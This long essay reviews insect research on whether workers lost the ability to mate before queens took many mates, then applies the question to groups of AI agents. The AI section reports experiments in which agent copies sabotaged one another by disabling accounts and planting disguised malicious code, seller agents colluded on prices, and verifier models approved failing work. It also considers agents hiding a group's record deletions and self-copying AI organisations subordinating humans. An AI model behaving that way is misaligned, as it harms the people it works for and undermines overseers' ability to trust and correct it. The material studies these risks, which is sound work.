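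The ant test also excludes sweat bees, hover wasps and paper wasps, which provided much of the evidence in 2008. Outside the ants, these groups account for most of the colonies with helpers that can mate. The newer test's evidence is not entirely new, because some of its ant mating data come from a compilation that Hughes and two colleagues published in 2008.

Statistical power is also a problem. The 2008 relationships explained about 3 to 4 per cent of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.2. A test on 60 independent species would detect an effect of that size only about one time in three, by the usual formula for a simple correlation. Related species are not independent, so the real chance is lower.

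Finding no exceptions would be only weak evidence that the loss was required, because the sample is so small. If the 60 species are typical, workers can mate in about six of them, and queens have more than two effective mates in a third. If the traits were unrelated, the chance that queens in all six species would have two or fewer effective mates would be (2/3)⁶, or 9 per cent.

The null result rules out a strong general trend in which ant workers become less fertile as queens take more mates, but the theory never required such a trend. Turner suggests that relatedness may matter less in lineages that have already separated into queens and workers, as the usual account of late polyandry assumes.

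### Colony size as a common cause

Worker fertility and mate number might both depend on a third factor, and the leading candidate is colony size. In a large colony, a worker has little chance of replacing the queen, so she loses little if she cannot mate. A large colony may also catch more infections, because more foragers come and go, and so gain more from having workers with different fathers. Larger colonies alone could then lead workers to stop mating and queens to take more mates, without either change making the other possible.

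Both halves of this idea have some support. *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants* (Bell-Roberts et al., 2024) compared colony size with effective mate number in 109 species. On logarithmic scales the slope was 1.25 (interval 0.50 to 2.03), so a species with twice as many mates typically has colonies about 2.4 times as large. But mate number accounts for only 8 per cent of the variation in colony size. Stingless bees are an exception to the pattern, with large colonies and singly mated queens.

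Turner and colleagues found that workers are less fertile in ant species with larger colonies (221 species, interval for the effect 0.07 to 0.56). They also split 124 species into small-colony and large-colony groups at the median of 214 workers, and estimated how often worker mating appears and disappears in each group. Workers tended to lose the ability to mate in species with large colonies and regain it in species with small ones. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a model where colony size and worker mating evolve together than one where they evolve separately, was between 2.6 and 5.6. Values from 2 to 6 count as positive but not strong evidence.

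A more direct check was inconclusive. Turner's thesis estimates that colonies had about 250 workers in ancestors that kept worker mating and about 700 in those about to lose it. The difference is in the expected direction but is not statistically significant, and the interval for the second figure runs from 25 to nearly 20,000.

#### What path analysis can and cannot tell

Both teams used path analysis to infer causes from correlations. In this method, researchers draw diagrams in which each arrow stands for a direct effect, then test the predictions that follow from each diagram. For example, if colony size affects both mate number and worker fertility, and nothing else links the two, then mate number should not be correlated with worker fertility among species with equally large colonies. Researchers test each prediction with a regression that allows for shared ancestry. They combine the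 results into one score for each diagram, reject diagrams that fit badly and rank the rest.

Bell-Roberts and colleagues used this method on a similar puzzle. Ant species whose queens have more mates also have more worker castes, such as soldiers and small nurses (slope 0.47, interval 0.04 to 0.91). The team compared four diagrams in 94 species. The best diagram, with 67 per cent of the total support, had an arrow from colony size to the number of worker castes and none from mate number. On that evidence, mate number and worker castes go together mainly because both go with colony size, rather than because genetic diversity leads to specialised workers.

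The same could be true of mate number and worker mating, but neither team tested it. Bell-Roberts and colleagues drew an arrow from colony size to mate number in all four of their diagrams. They assumed that direction because of the argument about disease, so their analysis cannot confirm it. The effect might run the other way, with more diverse colonies growing larger. Turner and colleagues drew no direct arrow between mate number and worker fertility because they had found no correlation.

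The direction of causation between colony size and worker fertility is also unsettled. The path analysis, with 44 species, supported effects in both directions, while the test on 124 species found no sign that losing worker mating makes colonies grow. The loss of mating indirectly helps to cause polyandry if it lets colonies grow and large colonies then favour more mates, but not if growth causes both changes. With only these three traits, the two explanations make the same testable prediction, that mating ability and mate number are unrelated at a given colony size, so path analysis cannot distinguish them without further information.

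The lack of a correlation between mate number and worker fertility in 60 species does not count against a common cause either. When two traits are correlated only through a third, their correlation is roughly the product of their correlations with that third trait. Colony size has a correlation of about 0.28 with mate number. If its correlation with worker fertility is similar in size, the expected correlation between mate number and fertility is only about 0.08, and detecting that reliably would take over a thousand independent species.

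#### Feeding the larvae

Adult control of larval feeding may be a deeper cause than colony size. In some ant species, larvae with long necks and toothed jaws feed themselves on whole prey, while in others the larvae are nearly helpless and adults feed them one by one. In *Innovation in ant larval feeding facilitated queen-worker divergence and social complexity*, Matte and LeBoeuf (2025) used the larval anatomy of 733 species as a guide to feeding and inferred that the fully passive form, without a long neck or teeth, evolved nine times. It evolved along with larger size differences between queens and workers, which were associated with larger colonies and less fertile workers.

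Matte and LeBoeuf did not include mate number, but their idea is relevant to it. Adults that control food can decide which larvae become queens, and larvae have more to gain from becoming queens when the colony has many fathers. Control over feeding could therefore be the real requirement for high polyandry, and the loss of worker mating could simply accompany it. The distribution of toothless larvae, which eat soft food, weakly supports this. Army ants are the only ants in their subfamily that have them, and fungus-growing ants have them too. But many ants with singly mated queens also have toothless larvae, so control over feeding would be at most a requirement for polyandry, not a cause of it.

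### Whether anything blocks the other order

If the loss was required, some mechanism must stop polyandry from evolving before it. Nonacs (2014), in *Resolving the evolution of sterile worker castes*, found that the usual mechanism depends on who makes workers sterile. He modelled a species whose workers can each still produce an offspring and calculated how many extra offspring the queen must produce for each one a worker gives up. The right-hand column assumes five equally successful fathers.

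| Who imposes sterility | One father | Five fathers |
|---|---|---|
| The mother | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The worker herself | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Other workers, if she could have both sexes | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Other workers, if she could have only sons | 1.50 | 0.70 |

The benefit needed for worker sterility to spread rises with the number of fathers when a worker gives up reproduction herself, stays the same when mothers impose sterility, and falls when sisters impose it. Workers can still evolve to give up reproduction in colonies with many fathers if the benefit is large enough. Simulations mostly agreed, although sterility imposed by sisters could still spread faster under single mating when the benefit was large. Colonies with one father differ more from each other, which strengthens selection between colonies.

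The model starts with workers that cannot become effective queens, so none of them can take over the nest. That removes the conflict that extra fathers would worsen most, so the model does not show that high polyandry can coexist with workers that mate.

Nonacs (2011) kept the takeovers in an earlier model, published in *Monogamy and high relatedness do not preferentially favor the evolution of cooperation*. In his simulations, a new gene for helping often spread faster when females had several mates, because more families then contained at least one helper. He later explained that this result depends on what happens when the mother dies, and he reports that changing this assumption alone reverses it. Multiple mating favours helping if a helper inherits the nest, but single mating favours it if the group dies with the mother, as in a rival model by Fromhage and Kokko.

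Helpers in early colonies could plausibly have inherited nests, so a lineage could perhaps have evolved helpers and queens with many mates together. But the chance of inheriting a nest also gives helpers a reason to keep the ability to mate. Nobody has found such a lineage, which would look like a paper wasp with highly polyandrous queens.

### Four ways to read the order

Four explanations could account for this order. Workers' loss of mating may be a precondition for high polyandry. A common cause may produce both. Polyandrous colonies with workers that mate may arise but die out or change back, so that biologists see only the survivors. Or the order may be due to chance. These explanations make different predictions about two kinds of lineage.

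| Reading | Large colonies whose workers can mate | Highly polyandrous lineages whose workers regain mating |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Queens have few mates | None, unless queens first return to few mates |
| Common cause | Queens have as many mates as in other large colonies | Possible, mainly if colonies shrink |
| Selective survival | Some queens have many mates, but only in young lineages | Appear, but do not last |
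| Chance | No pattern in a large enough sample | No pattern in a large enough sample |

A common cause probably explains part of the pattern, but colony size is too weakly related to mate number to explain all of it. The two share only 8 per cent of their variation, which should leave many exceptions, yet the 2008 comparison found none in 267 species. Chance is hard to rule out because the whole pattern rests on about four losses, but it doesn't explain why paper wasps, which have had so much time and occasionally mate twice, never evolved regular multiple mating.

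Under both the precondition and survival readings, high polyandry and workers that can mate do not occur together for long, and the usurper's growing reward is a reason why. The readings differ over whether the combination ever appears. The strict precondition reading looks doubtful, because nothing about a worker's anatomy stops her mother from taking a third mate. The native bumblebees of Hokkaido seem to have gone from one mate to several within about three decades, and their workers may be able to mate. The claim that polyandry could last only after workers lost the ability to mate is easier to defend than the claim that it could arise only then.

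The reconstructions also cannot correct for survival bias, because their methods do not account for whether a combination of traits makes extinction more likely. If polyandrous colonies with mating workers died out quickly, they would leave no trace in the tree. Other models estimate a separate extinction rate for each combination, but they need many more independent changes than biologists have found.

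The most useful new data would be mate counts from species whose workers can mate, especially those with large colonies. If a third of such lineages would be highly polyandrous without any barrier, the chance of finding none in eight independent lineages would be 4 per cent. If the true share were one in ten, it would take 29 lineages to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Swarm-founding paper wasps are candidates because some have large colonies, but many of these colonies get their diversity from having several queens.

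Some of the work can be done without new fieldwork. Turner and colleagues tested whether worker mating evolves together with colony size and with queen number, and the same method would work for high polyandry. Turner's thesis contains an evolutionary tree of ants, bees and wasps, assembled from 33 published trees, which would allow the test to include the groups missing from the ant test. Identifying the lineages in which workers regained mating, and counting their breeders' mates, would show whether Nonacs's prediction fails or has never been properly tested.

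An experiment could test the mechanism. Researchers can inseminate bumblebee queens artificially, and bumblebee workers can mate under some conditions, so researchers should be able to compare colonies with one father and colonies with many. Workers probably cannot tell how many fathers their colony has, so they may behave the same way in both within one generation. The experiment could instead measure how often a mated worker takes over and how many offspring she then leaves, which would show whether usurpation is a serious enough threat to keep high polyandry from lasting.

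## Does the order carry over to groups of AI agents?

Colonies with many fathers seem to last only where workers have little to gain by leaving or taking over. Some groups of AI agents may face a similar problem. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. In an AI collective, several agents work together on shared tasks. They may all be copies of one model, or developers may combine models from different companies. If the insect order reflects a general rule, developers should make sure a group will hold together before they make it diverse. The argument would run like this:

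1. Diversity among the members of a group brings conflict between them.
2. Conflict breaks up a group if its members can gain by defecting, which means pursuing their own ends at the group's expense.
3. A cohesion mechanism prevents this by keeping members working for the group's goal even where their own goals differ.
4. So a group should have a cohesion mechanism before it becomes diverse.

Applying this order to groups of AI agents is an extrapolation from the insect research. Even in insects, nobody has shown that the order was required. The argument also requires an AI collective to have counterparts to relatedness, mating and the loss of mating, and these counterparts are extrapolations too.

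| In the insect colony | Nearest counterpart among AI agents | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | Overlap between the agents' goals | Developers can assign goals directly |
| Ability to mate | Power to gain by pursuing one's own ends | Agents do not breed |
| Loss of mating ability | Lasting loss of that power | Developers can usually restore it |
| Many fathers | Agents built on different models | Different models can have the same goal |

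### Shared weights and shared goals

Shared weights are a poor counterpart to relatedness in models that follow instructions. Two copies of a model have identical weights (the numbers that training adjusts), much as two cells of an animal have identical genes. But identical genes unite cells because natural selection has shaped the cells to spread those genes. Identical weights would unite copies in this way only if the model aimed to spread its weights, and a model that follows instructions aims at whatever the instructions describe.

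Copies can therefore have opposed interests. If a buyer and a seller use the same model to negotiate a price, one copy loses every pound the other gains. Even copies with identical instructions can conflict if the goal refers to the agent that has it. For example, two agents that each try to finish their own task first will compete for the same computer.

Copies can also become less alike. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered software emulations of human brains, which would diverge after copying as they interacted with one another. He still expected evolutionary pressure to favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Shared origin can also affect a group in ways that have little to do with common interests. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that agents put more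 pressure on an agent from their own model family than agents from another family do.

Overlap between goals is a better counterpart, and it gives a rough version of Hamilton's rule. Suppose an agent gives a colleague's score a weight of *w* relative to its own. Helping serves the agent's goals when *wb* > *c*, where *b* is what the colleague gains and *c* is what the agent gives up. An agent that could add 15 points to a colleague's score by giving up 10 of its own would help if *w* were 1 but not if *w* were 0.5, because 0.5 × 15 is 7.5, which is less than 10.

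A queen can control how closely her daughters are related only by choosing how many males to mate with. A developer can try to set *w* to 1 for every agent, whichever company trained it, by telling them all to maximise the group's total score. But an instruction may not determine what a model pursues. Models with different training may have different unintended goals, and a developer may not notice until those goals conflict.

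The first premise is therefore true of diversity in goals but not of diversity in general. When a honeybee queen takes another mate, his sperm both adds useful variation, such as resistance to a disease, and lowers relatedness among her workers. AI developers can at least try to get useful variation without differing goals. A group could combine a model that is good at mathematics with one that is good at writing, both working towards the same goal.

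### What an agent could gain by defecting

When a worker mates and takes over the nest, her offspring inherit the genes that made her likely to do so. Present AI systems have no equivalent. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes them as having "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update them and keep the improvements, but the systems do not produce offspring.

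An agent without offspring can still defect if training has left it with a goal that defecting serves. It might use up computing time that others need, hide a mistake or copy itself to another machine. But there is no process that would make such behaviour more common from one generation to the next.

Developers could create that process by accident. If they train agents on individual scores, and an agent can score higher by taking credit for another agent's work, later versions will tend to take more credit. This resembles selection within a colony, which disappears when only the queen reproduces. Training agents only on the group's results would remove the reward for taking credit, but it could reward agents that let others do the work. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) describes other ways AI researchers have tried to align incentives, including a global agent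 that shapes the incentives of a group of selfish learners.

The comparison with insects would become much closer if AI systems reproduced without human direction. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In an ecosystem scenario, an agent that could copy itself would have something like the ability to mate. It could also change faster than an insect lineage because, as a release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN explains, evolving AI could pass on traits acquired during use.

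People disagree about how close this is. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) doubts that it is close, although it agrees with Müller and colleagues that the debate about AI risk needs more evolutionary thinking. The breeder scenario better describes a group in which people choose, copy and switch off the members, and the pressure towards defection there depends largely on what those people reward.

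Another part of the second premise is that conflict breaks up groups. An insect colony that falls apart leaves few or no descendants, but the operator of an AI collective can restart it or replace a member, so conflict is more likely to spoil the group's work than to end the group. The more serious case is an agent that takes over coordination, along with the group's budget and passwords. This is the closest equivalent to a worker replacing the queen, and the agent's incentive to do it would depend on how far its goals differed from the coordinator's.

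Human organisations are a reason to doubt that diverse groups can last only if members lose the ability to leave. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, points out that people's roles are mostly behavioural and often reversible. A person can belong to a family, a workplace and a tennis club at once. McShea thinks these overlapping memberships make human groups less well bounded than a cell or an animal, but people still cooperate on a large scale.

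AI collectives may have even looser boundaries, since copies of one model can work in thousands of groups at once. They could be more like firms than beehives, held together by contracts, pay and supervision while their members keep other options.

### Whether cohesion has to come first

A worker without a sperm store cannot get one back by changing her behaviour. Most controls on AI agents are less permanent. An operator can cut off an agent's internet access and restore it a minute later, or a software fault may restore it by mistake. Building a model without a certain skill is closer to the worker's loss. McShea describes a "complexity drain" in the parts of larger organisms. For example, the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, which supplies a cell's energy, lost many of its genes, and cells in highly integrated animals have fewer internal parts than free-living single-celled organisms.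 A group of narrow models, each unable to do the others' work, would be a rough AI equivalent.

Cohesion does not always depend on permanent loss in animals either. Bourke gives naked mole-rats and epiponine wasps as examples. Neither has a permanent worker caste, yet breeders and helpers depend completely on each other to produce young. They also build shared nests or tunnels, recruit foragers and defend the colony together.

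The argument for putting cohesion *first* is weaker still, because the order in insects reflects a limit on natural selection that does not apply to designers. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, discuss hosts that reduce conflict by limiting the diversity of the microbes living in them. Selection can favour this only if it benefits the host immediately, not because the microbes will later evolve to be more cooperative. Similarly, no lineage of wasps could have given up worker mating to prepare for queens with many mates.

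Developers can prepare for conflict by building controls before they mix different models, or by introducing both together. They can also mix the models first in a closed test, see what conflicts arise and design controls to suit. This reverses the insect order, but it may be the better method, because controls that work for copies of one model could fail when another model joins. Whichever order developers choose, a group with conflicting goals needs a cohesion mechanism by the time its conflicts can do serious harm.

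Diversity may even help produce cohesion. West and colleagues argue that ants, bees and wasps, unlike termites, can need an extra step to settle the conflict over sons. Single mating takes a lineage as far as obligate colony life. Multiple mating then favours worker policing, which can remove most of the remaining conflict. On this account, honeybees have become a new kind of individual, but *Melipona* stingless bees, which produce surplus queens, have not.

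Workers may also have reasons to police each other when they share one father, but the possibility that mixed paternity encourages policing still matters for AI. Agents built on one model may overlook the same mistakes or recognise the same opportunity to cheat, so a reviewer built on another model could be a better check. Mixing models would then be part of the mechanism that keeps the group cohesive, which contradicts the assumption that this mechanism must come before diversity.

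### Bodies built from clones

If the order in insects reflects a general rule, it should appear in other major transitions, in which organisms that once reproduced separately came to reproduce only as part of a larger whole. The best comparison is the origin of multicellular life. *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) compared 168 species from nearly all the multicellular lineages. In 149, groups form when daughter cells stay with their parents, so all the cells are clones. In the other 19, separate cells come together and may be genetically different.

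They then asked which species were obligately multicellular, meaning they can complete their life cycle only as a group. *Dictyostelium* slime moulds are not, because they can live as single cells for many generations and gather into a fruiting body only under harsh conditions.

| How groups form | Lineages | Obligately multicellular |
|---|---|---|
| Cells stay with their parents | 12 | 9 |
| Separate cells come together | 5 | 0 |

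If the nine obligate lineages were picked at random from the 17, the chance that all nine would have clonal groups would be about 0.9 per cent. This calculation treats the lineages as independent. Fisher and colleagues also found the association in an analysis that allowed for shared ancestry, but they caution that multicellularity has evolved only a few times, especially through separate cells joining together.

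Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. These differences are more impressive because relatedness in non-clonal species can be very high, up to 0.98 in one estimate. Low relatedness can also undo existing cooperation. In an earlier experiment, one *Dictyostelium* species lost the ability to form fruiting bodies when researchers kept it at low relatedness.

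Bourke explains that clones are a stronger starting point than families because even a family with one father has conflict over who should replace the queen. In a clone, the cells are all equally related, so it makes no genetic difference which ones reproduce. Conflict appears only later, when mutations accumulate as the body grows and some cause cancer.

This supports the idea that interests must be aligned before a group becomes tightly integrated, but it matches only part of the insect pattern. Honeybees and leaf-cutter ants went on to build colonies from the daughters of many fathers, whereas the clonal lineages in the comparison kept building bodies from cells that carry the same genes. Those cells became diverse in function, forming nerve, muscle and skin.

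An AI developer who followed the multicellular example would therefore start with copies of one model, give them different roles, and might never add a second model. The copies would match the cells of a body only if they all served the same goal. Fisher and colleagues mention that starting from a single cell may also make coordination easier, because the cells share a developmental history. Copies of a model also share such a history, which might help them coordinate even if their goals differed.

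### Partners that started out different

The complex cell, from which animals, plants and fungi descend, arose in the opposite order, with diversity before integration. Two unrelated microbes joined, and one became the mitochondrion.

The biologist David Queller proposed in 1997 that transitions like these come in two types. Fraternal transitions join relatives, such as the cells of a body or the members of an ant colony, and egalitarian transitions join unrelated partners. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes the first as unions of "like kinds", which gain mostly from being larger, and the second as unions of "unlike kinds", which gain from doing different things. Partners in an egalitarian transition can still end up unequal. The mitochondrion, for example, lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus.

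The table gives the contrast from a talk by Queller, in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*. The last column is an extrapolation to a group of agents built on different models.

| | Fraternal | Egalitarian | Mixed group of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Alike and exchangeable | Unlike and not exchangeable | Unlike, but often exchangeable |
| Do some members give up reproduction for others? | Yes | No | Does not apply |
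| First advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour | Division of labour, or different mistakes |
| What controls conflict | Kinship | Mutual dependence | Instructions, permissions and monitoring |

A mixed group looks more egalitarian than fraternal, because its members have separate origins and each may be good at something before they meet. West and colleagues note that partners from different species can also be specialised before they form a group, whereas members of one species would be expected to divide up their work only afterwards. A group of copies looks more fraternal, particularly if its members take on different roles only after joining.

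So the insect order is a poor guide to mixed groups, for which an order taken from fraternal transitions was never likely to be right. But the egalitarian cases do not show that unrelated partners get along without help. West and colleagues describe two ways in which partners of different species come to cooperate:

- **Shared inheritance.** A microbe that passes only from a host to the host's offspring can spread only if the host reproduces. This works best when all the microbes in a host are clones, since otherwise they compete with each other.
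- **Sanctions.** Legumes give more resources to the root bacteria that cooperate better, and some squid expel bacteria that fail to produce light. Sanctions can work even if the bacteria in a host are not closely related.

Mitochondrial and nuclear genes remained in conflict after the two microbes joined. Bourke explains that the conflict became manageable because offspring inherit mitochondria from only one parent, which keeps different mitochondrial lineages from competing within a cell. The complex cell therefore combines two very different kinds of partner but limits variation within one of them.

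Developers could imitate shared inheritance by keeping or replacing a mixed group of agents as a whole, so that no agent's future depends on outdoing the others. They could imitate sanctions by giving less work or computing time to agents that let the group down. Either measure would matter only for agents whose training or goals respond to what happens to them, and a developer may find it easier to change an agent's instructions.

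Rainey applies the egalitarian model to partnerships between AI and humans. He argues that if AI systems came to reproduce and evolve as separate lineages, their interests could diverge from those of their human partners, and the partnership would need policing, sanctions or a choice of partners to last. The same reasoning seems to apply to partnerships between two AI lineages, though Rainey does not make that case.

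He also suggests that outside arrangements, which biologists call scaffolds, can align partners before they have any internal way of doing so. *Individuality Through Ecology* points out that one partner can act as a scaffold for another, so a scaffold need not be part of the non-living environment. The servers, access rules and human supervisors of an AI collective could be a scaffold. If they are, the group may stay together only while they remain, and its behaviour under supervision would be weak evidence of how it would behave unsupervised.

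### Whom cohesion serves

The argument so far treats cohesion as a good thing, because biologists judge it by the success of the group. Worker policing helps the colony, but the theory doesn't require it to benefit anyone outside. A cohesive AI collective would likewise be better at pursuing its goal, so if that goal is bad for people, cohesion would make the collective more harmful.

Shulman suggested in 2010 that a group of software copies willing to sacrifice themselves could help to solve coordination problems between countries, but that its greater abilities and internal coordination could also increase the risk that it would override human values. In a talk that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he compared such groups to the social insects.

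People could also lose control while belonging to the group. Rainey notes that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. That could change if AI systems held a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods, because someone could copy the systems to a new site and hire new staff. Competition might then favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably, and those firms would tend to keep employees who complied with the AI's decisions.

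Schönfeldt develops this idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* and tentatively concludes that it could happen without anyone intending it. Both the humans and the AI agents could lose autonomy. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them.

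These scenarios are speculative and require organisations that copy themselves. A more immediate problem is that cohesion can make a group harder to correct. Suppose one agent notices that the others in its group are deleting records they were told to keep. An agent that always works for the group's goal might help hide the deletions, while one that can still act against the group could stop and tell a supervisor. A designer may therefore want to remove an agent's ability to pursue its own gain but keep its ability to refuse or report. Insect workers offer no model for this distinction, because they did not evolve under a supervisor.

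Irreversibility raises the same problem in a stronger form. West and colleagues consider a transition complete only when members can no longer reproduce outside the group and conflict is so low that the group acts as one individual. Even this dependence is not always permanent in nature, since some parasites have lost their mitochondria. The dependence and unity that make a colony successful would be a serious fault in an AI collective that people might need to retrain, divide or shut down. According to HUN-REN, Müller and colleagues want humans to keep complete control over whether AI systems reproduce. A similar precaution for groups of agents would be to ensure that people can remove any member and can do without the whole group.

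## Evidence from uniform and mixed groups of AI agents

If the insect order also held for AI, groups of copies of one model should be more cohesive than mixed groups, and mixed groups should do well only where something restrains conflict. Since 2025, researchers have tested parts of both predictions, but most of their experiments measure how well agents coordinate, not whether an agent would defect if it stood to gain.

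### Copies that fight and copies that collude

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provides some of the clearest evidence against relying on uniformity. Anthropic gave three copies of one model access to the same software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other. They disabled accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's.

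How the conflict ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 trials with each model, and 98 per cent of those with the highly capable Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never settled. Some of the truces came only after an agent had won by force and then backed down.

Agents that think alike can also cooperate when they are meant to compete. In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, each told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. The agents' behaviour in both experiments followed from their incentives, since only one language can win a rewrite, whereas every seller gains from high prices.

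Dividing goals between agents can harm a group even without sabotage. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who shared a resource, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. This fits the idea that the best counterpart to relatedness in AI collectives is overlap between goals. But a single agent also has all the information in one place, so some of the loss may come from poor communication between separate agents.

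### Cooperative and uncooperative models

How much a uniform group cooperates depends on the model its agents are built on. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) describes games, played on three kinds of network, in which agents could cooperate or defect. In mixed groups, agents built on the model Mistral cooperated 94 to 100 per cent of the time, and those built on Phi3 28 to 37 per cent. In uniform groups, the Mistral agents always cooperated, while the Phi3 agents still cooperated much less.

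Larger models also differ. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports a 48-fold spread in cooperation across models. The company that trained a model explained more of the variation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. A developer who combines models from several companies is therefore likely to get agents with different dispositions, even if they all receive the same instructions.

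Whether a new agent helps or harms a group depends on which agents are already in it. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested groups with different proportions of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. The o1 model reasons at length before it acts. Cooperation fell steadily as the share of o1 agents rose. The o1 agents earned more by free-riding on the others' contributions, and the GPT-4o agents then contributed less. This is a reason to keep o1 out of a group of GPT-4o agents. But the same trend means that a group of only o1 agents would cooperate least, so adding GPT-4o agents should help.

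One result better fits the order seen in insects. Players who expect to meet again often cooperate because each can punish the other later. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of cooperation weakens among language models when the players differ.

### Mixed teams and coordination

Mixed teams can also do worse when their members are not in conflict. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, tested teams of three in a survival game. Some tasks in the game require several agents to act at the same time, or one agent to finish what another started. The researchers scored these tasks separately from ordinary ones, as a percentage of the maximum reward.

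Each mixed team was compared with the average score of its three models when each played alongside two copies of itself. All six mixed teams coordinated worse than this average, by 3.3 points overall, although they did 1.1 points better on ordinary tasks. The table gives the coordination scores; those for the mixed teams are calculated from the published differences.

| Mixed team | Average of the uniform teams | Mixed team's score | Weakest uniform team |
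|---|---|---|---|
| Three sizes of Gemma 4 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 27B | 9.6 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.7 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma 4 models | 11.9 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| The same three with other roles | 11.9 | 8.6 | 8.8 |

The average may be too strict a standard, because one weak member can spoil a task that needs everybody. Three of the six mixed teams did better than the uniform team of their weakest member, and one of the other three fell short by only 0.2 points. Mixing probably lowers performance here, but it could be by less than 3.3 points.

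Team structure made at least as much difference. Changing who played which role raised one team's score from 5.0 to 8.6. In uniform Gemini teams, stopping the agents from sending messages cut the score from 17.5 to 5.3. Tessera and colleagues suggest that models may differ in how they communicate and plan. They treat the mixed-team results as preliminary because the results cover six teams in one game.

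Poor organisation also explains many failures outside games. Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined seven systems for running teams of agents on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure, as *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) recounts. About 42 per cent of failures came from how people had specified the system, such as vague roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37 per cent were classed as "inter-agent misalignment", which mostly means lost information and clashing assumptions rather than conflicting goals. The rest involved checking the work or ending the task. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models will not be enough, because even capable members fail in a badly organised group. This supports settling the structure first, but it applies equally to groups of identical agents and mixed groups.

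### Shared mistakes

The strongest case for early diversity is that copies of an agent tend to fail together. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of a software project. In another, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity all sent constant requests to try to get their own jobs accepted. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

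Using different models reduces this problem less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. A Google model and a Writer model agreed on 99.87 per cent of such questions, although no public information connects the two. Models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or other features, and when they were more accurate. The link with accuracy is worrying because developers prefer to build teams from accurate models.

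*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measures how shared errors affect a majority vote. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so on about 14 in every 100 the vote was wrong even though some model had the right answer.

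The effective number of agents in a team can be far below the actual number, much as the effective number of mates can be. If the answers of any two agents have a correlation of *ρ*, then by a standard formula for averages, *N* agents are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 independent agents, and no number of them is worth more than two.

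*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates this ceiling for teams that debate their answers:

| Questions | Ceiling for copies of one model | Ceiling for mixed teams |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Hard) | 1.18 | 1.86 |
| Mathematics (GSM-Hard) | 1.74 | 2.85 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 1.24 | 1.80 |

A team made up of copies of one agent is equivalent to fewer than two independent agents, however many copies it has. Mixing different agents raises this limit by 45 to 64 per cent, but even a large mixed team is equivalent to fewer than three.

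### Models that check other models

Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another's work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. A reviewer that differs from the agent it reviews should therefore be less biased, though that advantage may shrink as models improve.

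A verifier is not necessarily a good reviewer just because it is a different model from the one whose work it checks. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided programming tasks between a planner, an executor that did the work and a verifier that passed or failed it. It tested all 27 ways of filling these roles using three models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed an automatic test, they approved it 49 per cent of the time overall, 36 per cent for OpenAI's model and 77 per cent for Google's. In a separate experiment with the same model in every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points.

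One mixed team passed 26.7 per cent of its tasks, compared with 22.7 per cent for the all-Anthropic team, and cost about half as much. Over three rounds of 25 tasks, that is 20 passes against 17. Kim and colleagues found that the ranking of the 27 teams changed greatly from round to round, so the cost saving is better established than the quality gain.

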